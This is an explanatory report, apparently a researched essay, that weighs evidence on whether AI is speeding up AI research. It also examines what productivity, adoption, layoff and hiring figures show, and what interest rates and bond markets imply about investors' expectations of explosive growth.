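The scores might show a single jump instead of a lasting increase in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one large jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same trend before and after. That would be much weaker evidence for a feedback loop, since a single jump does not compound. Unreleased models make this reading harder to defend, because including the latest of them raised the estimated speed from 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

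The lower figure for all developers, 1.4, is also hard to interpret. METR's two possible explanations are that the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The index is poorly suited to measuring acceleration because it has no natural unit and many of the underlying benchmarks are close to saturation.

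Another explanation is the one-off shift of computing power to reinforcement learning, to which *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster growth of time horizons. Davidson agrees that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, not from more research effort. He takes this as slight evidence that effort improves models more readily than he had thought. But it would be poor evidence about the future if reinforcement learning made many improvements possible and developers have now made most of them.

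The result still surprised people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much AI helps researchers

If progress has doubled, AI must have multiplied the researchers' own output by much more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates this multiplier in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

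Models improve through better software and through more training computation. Since training computation has not grown faster than before, software must account for all of the acceleration. If the two normally contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement, because (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2. If software normally contributes two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.

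Research on software in turn needs labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that effective research effort is

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power growing no faster than before, tripling research effort requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the increase in labour needed by now to about tenfold. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days per calendar day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

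Anthropic's staff estimate their own productivity gain from AI at about 12 times. Such estimates may be unreliable, because the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in several economic models, assuming that the code was as good as before. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree with his analysis.

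Under Cotra's assumptions, doubling the labour would make software improve only 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast, which is near the bottom of METR's range.

### OpenAI's measures of research activity

OpenAI's figures show that its researchers took up agents quickly. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour. The median researcher by then used more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported spending of up to $23,000 a day.

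The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI cautions that agents may not be the main cause, because its computing power had also grown a great deal. Researchers now post fewer questions in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its advice sessions. These changes are clearer evidence that agents are helping.

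In November OpenAI listed experiments and changes to code among its research outputs, along with its own version of the Epoch index. Experiments and code are only steps towards a better model. If agents make it easy to test weak ideas, researchers can run twice as many experiments and learn little more. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

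The company believes that by September it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents wrote in August.

### Computing power as a limit

Many economists expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to slow the loop. Cotra's formula largely excludes this problem by using an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software research.

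METR's main estimate is evidence against such a tight limit, because doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Davidson argues that a speed-up this large, without faster growth in computing power, rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists defend. He may be right, but his argument depends on METR's main estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software needs to improve just 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5.

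Computing power could also become scarce later. Davidson has always considered this the most plausible form of the objection, and the recent speed-up is little evidence against it. He adds that some improvements to algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers might not find them without ever larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind that finding.

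In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power they used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. This fits the view that researchers have more ideas than they have computing power to test, although any company would try to keep such expensive equipment busy.

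### Judgement as a limit

More labour speeds up AI research only if it is the right kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models in which enough weak researchers can always equal a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Running a million copies of a model that can't choose a promising research direction improves only efficiency.

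METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In an earlier note, METR (2026) examined a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four record-breaking entries credited an AI agent alongside a person, but METR considered the agents' contributions relatively shallow. Teams had built all four agents specially for such research, and newer models are considerably better.

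Cotra's calculation suggests that AI can help a great deal even while people choose the direction, because experts spend much of their time on coding, debugging and analysis. But if choosing directions takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI cannot speed it up, AI can make the researcher at most ten times as productive. Cotra thinks the gain may already be about that large. Further acceleration would then require AI to take over some of the judgement, and nobody has yet measured how close it is to doing so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves research taste and vision for later work.

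METR's report convinced Davidson that AI companies will fully automate their research sooner than he had thought, because AI is already better at it and improving faster. He is only moderately more inclined to expect the loop to accelerate after that, and thinks it "still could go either way". Cotra is more alarmed, and calculates that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. Her extrapolation holds only if each gain in speed produces the next, and METR's data so far show only that one gain has occurred.

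Even without acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. An ability that would otherwise take ten years to develop would then take three to five. This would shorten any delays caused by the models' limits, but not the delays from trials and permits that Clancy described.

### From faster research to a faster economy

Better models raise growth only if people use them to produce other things. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this step in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, AI can do some share of the tasks in every sector, including research on software and chips. Advances in one field of research help the others, because better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, who design better chips, which can run more software. Higher output also pays for more research and computing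 power.

Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. A simplified calculation shows why the change can be abrupt. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in output pays for AI that eventually raises output by another b percent, which in turn pays for more AI, and so on. The total rise is

1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b) percent

If each gain leads to another b times as large, an initial gain of 1 percent adds up to 2 percent when b is 0.5 and 10 percent when b is 0.9. When b reaches one, the total grows without limit. A small increase in automation therefore matters far more when b is near one than when it is near zero.

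Davidson and colleagues calculate that, in their model, automating just 8 percent of tasks in every sector would double the long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent would make growth explosive. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than in other fields. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, the model's output becomes infinite within six years.

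These figures are so low largely because the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. Under that assumption, work that only people can do never holds back the rest, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model it does. With an elasticity below one, each additional AI worker adds less, and the extra growth fades. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset them.

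Past automation suggests that the bottlenecks are strong. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks in US private business each year since 1950, or about 16 percent per decade. That is more than the 13 percent threshold, yet US growth has stayed near 2 percent. The comparison is imperfect because earlier machines did little research, where the model's feedback loops are strongest. Still, 13 percent cannot serve as a warning level for the real economy.

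Davidson and colleagues note that growth may take many decades to become explosive in an economy just above the threshold, so it could continue at an ordinary rate for a generation. The six-year result requires software research to be fully automated, and OpenAI's agents still fail without human intervention at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them.

Fast growth also requires more computing power, and the recent record supports those who expect it. The stock of computing power has doubled every seven months, which means it more than triples each year, so at least one industry that depends on factories and power supplies has grown far faster than 30 percent a year. But that industry started small and could draw money, engineers and electricity from the rest of the economy, while the economy as a whole has nowhere else to draw them from.

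The research loop can explain flat productivity only for a limited time. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate, by October 2027 it will have made in two years the progress that used to take about four. If businesses outside software still gained little from such models, slow progress in AI would no longer be a good explanation, and weak links or slow adoption would be more likely causes.

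## What productivity, adoption and employment data show

Four years after ChatGPT's release, output per hour in US business was growing somewhat faster than in the 2010s, but more slowly than during the computer boom around 2000. Economists disagree about whether AI caused any of the speedup since the 2010s. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which publishes productivity figures every quarter.

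### Output per hour

US labour productivity was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent within the quarter, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at a rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked at 0.1 percent.

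An annualised rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace continued for a whole year. Productivity rose by about 0.9 percent during those three months. If statisticians had overestimated output by a quarter of a percent, the headline rate would have been a percentage point too high. A single quarter's rate can also be misleading. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the same quarter of 2025 at 4.9 percent annualised, but productivity was only 1.9 percent higher than a year before.

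Revisions can also be large. In November BLS raised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Earlier in the year, BLS (2026) had reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Anthropic's comparison in late 2025 had used 1.8 percent. The third-quarter figure will probably rise too. After BLS published it, the government raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If business output growth is revised up by the same 0.9 points and hours aren't revised, productivity growth will be about 4.5 percent for the quarter and 2.3 percent for the year.

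Longer averages are more reliable. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these annual rates for private business outside farming:

| Period | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 alone | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% |

These periods split in two the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, when labour productivity grew by roughly 3 percent a year. Growth since 2019 has been well below that and close to the average of 2.0 percent since 1987. It looks strong mainly in comparison with the weak years after 2007.

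Much of the improvement also came too early for language models to have caused it. The averages in the table imply that labour productivity grew by about 2.0 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, half a percentage point faster than from 2007 to 2019. ChatGPT was available for only the last of those four years. Growth averaged 2.6 percent in 2024 and 2025. AI may have contributed to that rise, but two years are too few to establish a new trend.

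The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* is more optimistic, putting the current productivity trend at 2.5 percent a year and suggesting it could rival the boom that began in 1997. But it also raises a doubt about the hours data, because employers leave unauthorised immigrants out of the state insurance records that BLS uses to correct its payroll survey. If BLS misses some of the hours these people work, it overstates output per hour. If it missed more of those hours in 2024 and 2025 than before, it also overstated productivity growth.

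The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, has made the best-known claim that AI has begun to raise productivity. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. He wrote before the government published fourth-quarter output figures. GDP grew at an annualised rate of only 0.2 percent that quarter, according to the figures Brown charts, and BLS put productivity growth for the year at 2.2 percent. Brynjolfsson may still be right that AI has started to help, but productivity accelerated less than he estimated.

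### Total factor productivity

BLS divides the 2.2 percent growth in labour productivity in 2025 into three parts. Workers had more equipment, buildings and software to use, which added 0.9 percentage points. A more experienced and better-educated workforce added 0.4. TFP, the part that neither explains, added 0.8. (The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding.)

AI could raise both capital per worker and total factor productivity (TFP). A firm that buys more servers and software gives each worker more capital, while a firm that gets better results from the same staff and equipment raises TFP. Acemoglu's forecast concerns TFP, as do most claims that AI will make the economy more efficient. TFP growth fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent in 2025, although models improved rapidly that year. This is only weak evidence against an effect from AI, because TFP growth often changes this much from year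 to year.

The gains in 2025 were also narrow. Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to the opening of a November 2026 Bureau of Labor Statistics report carried by Targeted News Service. If AI were already raising efficiency across the economy, productivity should have risen in more industries.

The clearest sign of faster productivity growth is in the information sector, which includes software publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The rise was also well above the sector's own average since 2010, which was 7.7 percent a year.

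The information sector employs 1.8 percent of US workers, so even rapid progress there has a limited effect on the total. If the sector produces about 5 percent of the country's output, growth there that is 6 points faster than usual adds 0.3 points to national growth. That is about four times the annual gain Acemoglu forecasts from AI. But data centres may explain much of the sector's faster growth. A data centre holds billions of dollars' worth of equipment and needs few staff, so a company that opens one raises its output per worker even if its programmers are no more productive. Total factor productivity accounts for the extra equipment, so measuring it would separate the effect of data centres from that of more productive programmers.

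### How AI investment enters GDP

The AI boom affects GDP long before anyone uses the new data centres. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and software investment at 9.6 percent. But imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods also surged, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP:

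GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, including $75 million on equipment from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so US GDP rises by $25 million, the value of the domestic construction work. The 75 percent share is realistic, because analysts cited by TechSpot estimate that about three-quarters of the big technology companies' planned spending could add to the GDP of Taiwan and other Asian manufacturing centres rather than US GDP.

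The $25 million of construction work raises GDP without raising productivity if the builders produce about as much per hour as the average worker. It may raise GDP by less than $25 million, because data centres compete with home building for workers such as electricians. Rainey attributes a 3.3 percent fall in residential investment to data centres displacing home building.

Estimates of AI's contribution to GDP growth vary widely, largely because of how they treat imports. Gizmodo reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information processing equipment and software. Economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed 39 percent of growth in the third quarter to AI-related investment. Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at "basically zero". Futurism reports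 that he told an interviewer the effect was much smaller than people thought because the United States imports most AI equipment. The analyst Joseph Politano estimated that AI investment contributed roughly 0.2 of the year's 2.2 percentage points of growth.

Official figures may miss part of the effect. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman estimated in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Official GDP included only $45 billion of this, or 0.1 points a year. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (September 2026) again puts the net contribution to measured growth at about 0.1 points. By contrast, Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* describes AI as a major contributor to GDP growth, but accepts that it is not yet significantly boosting productivity.

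This dispute has little bearing on whether AI will transform the economy. The estimates mostly measure spending on building AI systems, which raises GDP during construction whether or not the systems prove useful. Spending on this scale shows that investors expect large returns, but those returns would have to appear in the output of the businesses that use AI.

### Adoption by firms and workers

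About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. The Census counts a three-person shop and a hospital chain as one business each, so these percentages are not shares of the workforce.

The Productivity Institute attributes an earlier rise in measured AI adoption, from 10 to 17.4 percent, largely to a change in the wording of the Census question. A trend line through the whole series therefore overstates how quickly AI is spreading.

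Surveys of workers find wider use. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. The 53 percent figure is higher than the Census figure partly because the Census average counts large and small firms equally, even though large firms employ more people. Employees may also use chatbots that their employer has not formally adopted. Daily use is the better guide to productivity, since someone who uses a chatbot a few times a year is unlikely to work much faster.

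Profits have responded even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. This measure could miss some progress, because it doesn't count larger gains at companies that already benefited. But it suggests that better models did not lead many more companies to see an effect on their profits.

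We can roughly estimate how much this level of adoption could raise productivity. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, and found that users saved about 3 percent of their working time. If the 53 percent of Americans who use AI at work all saved that much, they would save 1.6 percent of total hours. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, provided that people used the freed time to produce something. Occasional users probably save less than 3 percent. Heavy users of 2026's agents probably save much more, since the Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024. An effect this size is compatible with the official figures, but nobody could identify it in them with confidence.

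### Layoffs and hiring

Companies have announced few layoffs that they attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 since May 2023, including 1,200 in October 2026 (Faisal 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). That averages about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3 percent of the 1.6 million people whom employers across the economy lay off or discharge each month.

Even that small share is uncertain. Faisal points out that Goldman has not shown how it counts these layoffs. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since blaming weak sales would worry investors, or it might replace people with AI and not mention it. Goldman also reports 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, more than the number of layoffs. But a laid-off copywriter is unlikely to get one of those jobs, and many of them will end if the building boom does.

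Employers can also reduce staff by not hiring, which would hurt people looking for their first job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records for millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and compared how employment changed for each age group. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

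The comparison also allows for changes that affect a whole firm. If a software company loses customers and cuts junior staff in every job by 10 percent, the exposed and unexposed jobs shrink equally and the study finds no effect. Something other than AI could still explain the result if it particularly affected beginners in exposed jobs. For example, technology companies hired unusually many junior programmers during the pandemic and may have needed fewer since.

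Faisal reports that an August 2026 update from Brynjolfsson's group, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, put employment of these young workers about 19 percent below where it would otherwise have been. This strengthens the case that AI is responsible, since the effects of pandemic hiring should have faded by then, not grown. But if workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7 percent of the workforce and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, a 19 percent fall amounts to less than 0.3 percent of all jobs, and some of the people affected will have found work elsewhere.

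Humlum and Vestergaard found no comparable effect in Denmark. They linked answers from their survey to official records of each person's earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use them, before and after ChatGPT's release. Their results rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. This is good evidence that chatbots had changed little for these workers by the end of 2024.

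The American and Danish studies may both be right. When a firm stops hiring beginners, the pay and hours of its existing staff don't change, so comparing people who already have jobs would mostly miss the drop in hiring. The Danish data also end before capable agents became available, and most of the growth in the American estimate came after that.

More recent reports find that the effect on jobs is spreading, though it remains limited. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Goldman described AI's effects on hiring as clearly visible but confined to "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo had found effects outside technology, in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes a few industries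 that use AI heavily, where output per worker is rising fast while payrolls shrink. Firms in those industries seem to be replacing some labour, which is closer to the substitution that Korinek's models require than anything in the national totals.

A strong economy could also be delaying layoffs. Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved layoffs caused by automation for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers*). Goldman expects the current low hiring and firing to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, the lack of a layoff wave in 2026 is only weak evidence that AI cannot replace workers. A better test will be whether employers rehire people in jobs exposed to AI after the next recession.

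### Nordhaus's test and the Transformation Tracker

In 2021, William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching an "economic singularity", a point beyond which improvements in computing and AI would reinforce one another and growth would rise rapidly. He proposed six signs that it was approaching and concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now monitors similar signs in *The Transformation Tracker*.

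The tracker uses three of Nordhaus's six signs: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology within capital. It leaves out how easily machines can replace labour and the productivity gains that official statistics miss, because no one regularly estimates either. It also omits the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise. The Stanford researchers think this ratio might rise while firms build data centres, then fall once each machine produces more, so a change in either direction would be hard to interpret.

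They add indicators of their own, making twelve in all. These are the ratings for July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth of output; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

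No indicator counted as evidence against a transformation, but the researchers saw "no decisive evidence" for one.

The two supply-chain measures test whether production is moving towards machines making machines without human labour, a central idea in the growth models. When someone spends a dollar on electronics, part of it pays the manufacturer's workers, part pays for its machines, and part goes to suppliers, who divide their income in the same way. Adding up the payments to capital at every stage gives the share of the dollar that capital ultimately receives. A share of 100 percent would mean production without human labour, as in Trammell and Korinek's model of an economy that can manufacture its own workers. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly.

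The ratings depend on the choice of baseline, which assumes that each indicator's earlier trend stopped in 2010. For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how widely the data vary around it. They then simulate recent values that vary by the same amount around the 2010 level. A recent average above 95 percent of the simulated values counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one in the lowest fifth as evidence against.

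An indicator can therefore receive a strong rating just by continuing its existing trend. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since 1997 and stood at 40 percent in 2010. By 2026 it would be 44.8 percent, exactly on its long-run trend. If its normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 points, it would still be 2.4 standard deviations above its 2010 level, well past the 95 percent threshold of about 1.6.

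Both of the strong ratings fit this description. The researchers note that capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets, continue their "historical upward trend". They chose the 2010 baseline because they count the persistence of such trends as evidence. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy has been moving towards automation for decades, but it doesn't help much in judging whether language models have changed anything since 2022, since both trends are much older. The same applies to labour's share of output, which fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

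If nothing had changed since 2010, twelve indicators would on average produce 0.6 strong ratings and 1.8 mild ones by chance. The actual numbers are two and four. Without the two old trends, four mild ratings remain, which is only slightly more than chance would explain. These mostly concern investment and electricity, which is consistent with a large build-up of computing equipment that has not yet raised productivity.

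### What each view predicted for 2026

Acemoglu's forecast is almost impossible to test with national statistics. If TFP growth fluctuates randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an extra gain has to be twice the uncertainty in the average before anyone can detect it, then

years of data needed = (2 × 1 / extra growth per year)²

This gives the following results for the forecasts of TFP growth discussed earlier:

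| Forecast | Extra TFP growth per year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | about 800 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 | about 280 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 | 15 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 | 1 |

The calculation is generous because it assumes that TFP growth without AI is known. Official figures can still rule out the largest effects quickly. If TFP would otherwise have grown at 0.9 percent a year, its average since 1987, the extreme scenario implies growth of about 3 percent a year, but actual growth in 2025 was 0.8 percent. The 4.2 percent growth at the start of Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation is about twice the recent rise in labour productivity. An economy-wide acceleration on either scale had therefore not begun by 2025, and labour productivity shows little sign of one beginning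 in 2026.

Most people who expect AI to transform the economy did not predict that it would do so by 2026, least of all those who think AI will first automate its own research. On their view, there should have been heavy investment in computing and large gains within AI companies in 2026, and there were. But an investment boom is also compatible with the other two views, since investors often spend heavily on technologies that pay off late or never.

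The slow view predicted roughly what happened: fairly wide but shallow use, higher profits at few companies, and early gains in software and a handful of other industries. Acemoglu's view predicted almost the same, and his point that AI has had no clear effect on overall employment still holds. The results for young workers count slightly against him because they suggest that AI is already replacing people in some occupations, but they don't show that it does so cheaply enough to raise productivity much.

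Data from the industries that adopted AI first can distinguish these two views better than national totals can. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms already use AI, so slow adoption can't hold back their gains for much longer. If total factor productivity in these industries keeps growing faster than it did before 2022, even after data-centre construction slows, other industries could expect similar gains once their adoption catches up. If growth returns to its old rate while adoption stays high, Acemoglu's low estimate will look more credible, because the firms best placed to benefit from AI will have made few lasting gains.

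## What interest rates, AI revenue and forecasters imply

People who expect AI to transform the economy in ten or twenty years have reason to act on that belief now. If enough investors shared it, financial markets would react long before productivity did. Customers' spending on AI and economists' forecasts are other early signs.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today. If most people expected this, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of explosive growth would therefore cause a large rise in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The simplest version of the argument uses a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

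r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Impatience, ρ, is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait for it. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much.

With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. For example, suppose someone consumes $100 this year and expects to consume $130 next year. An extra dollar this year is worth 1.3 times as much to them as an extra dollar next year, and about 1 percent more because they would have to wait for the later dollar. They will lend a dollar only if they get back at least 1.3 × 1.01, or about $1.31.

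Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people who doubt they will survive have less reason to save. A 5 percent chance of extinction each year would raise the rate by about 5 percentage points. Share prices are harder to interpret, since faster growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

Chow and his co-authors tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Using professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries, they also found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. Earlier researchers had often found a weak or even negative relationship, but many used short-term rates, which central banks adjust to manage the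 business cycle, or estimated expected inflation from past inflation.

This is reasonable evidence that the rule works for ordinary differences in growth. No country in the data had expected growth near 30 percent, so applying the rule to explosive growth relies on theory.

### What rates of 3 percent rule out

Real rates have risen but are not extraordinary. In August 2026 the US government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). With the values of ρ and γ used above, a 30-year rate of 3 percent corresponds to growth of 2 percent a year. Ten-year inflation-linked bonds sold in July at 2.438 percent, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026). Together the two yields imply a rate of roughly 3.2 percent for the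 twenty years after 2036, so investors were not expecting much faster growth in those decades either.

The rate would be much higher if investors were confident of explosive growth, but it says less about smaller probabilities. Take a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years. If growth stays at 2 percent, the rule values it at about 41 cents today. If growth jumps to 30 percent after 20 years, the bond is worth only 2.5 cents, because people will by then be so rich that a dollar hardly matters to them. Investors who think the two futures equally likely would pay the average, about 22 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 5.1 percent. Other probabilities give these rates:

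| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 points. Other forces easily move rates by that much. Tipswatch attributes most of the rise in real yields during 2026 to an inflation shock. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that some economists attribute the higher rates of the early 2020s to expected government deficits as well as expected productivity gains from AI. Technology companies have also borrowed heavily to build data centres, and that borrowing raises rates whether or not the data centres pay off.

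In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin thinks rates are strong evidence that investors do not expect growth of 30 percent, or even 10 percent, in the near future. But he says it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors expect 5 percent, since long-term rates have risen by about 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. The ten-year real rate was elevated in July but not clearly outside its historical range, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

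### Whether the bond market can be trusted

Low interest rates are evidence about what investors believe, and investors could be wrong. In the January 2023 blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish left open whether transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

They have a good reply to anyone who simply dismisses the market: people who disagree with it can make money. A 30-year bond of the kind described above loses about a quarter of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point. Someone who expected explosive growth could bet against such bonds and profit once other investors agreed, before any growth arrived. But the bet could lose money for years first. Few people can borrow enough to move the market for US government debt, and those most convinced that AI will transform the economy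 may prefer to buy shares in AI companies. The market could therefore be slow to reflect a belief that only a minority of investors hold.

The rule might also fail for AI. It assumes that people value extra money less as they get richer, but Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People would soon have little use for another dollar if the economy only made more of today's goods, but they might still value it if the economy kept inventing new ones, such as treatments for ageing. Chow and his co-authors accept that growth might not raise rates at all in that case.

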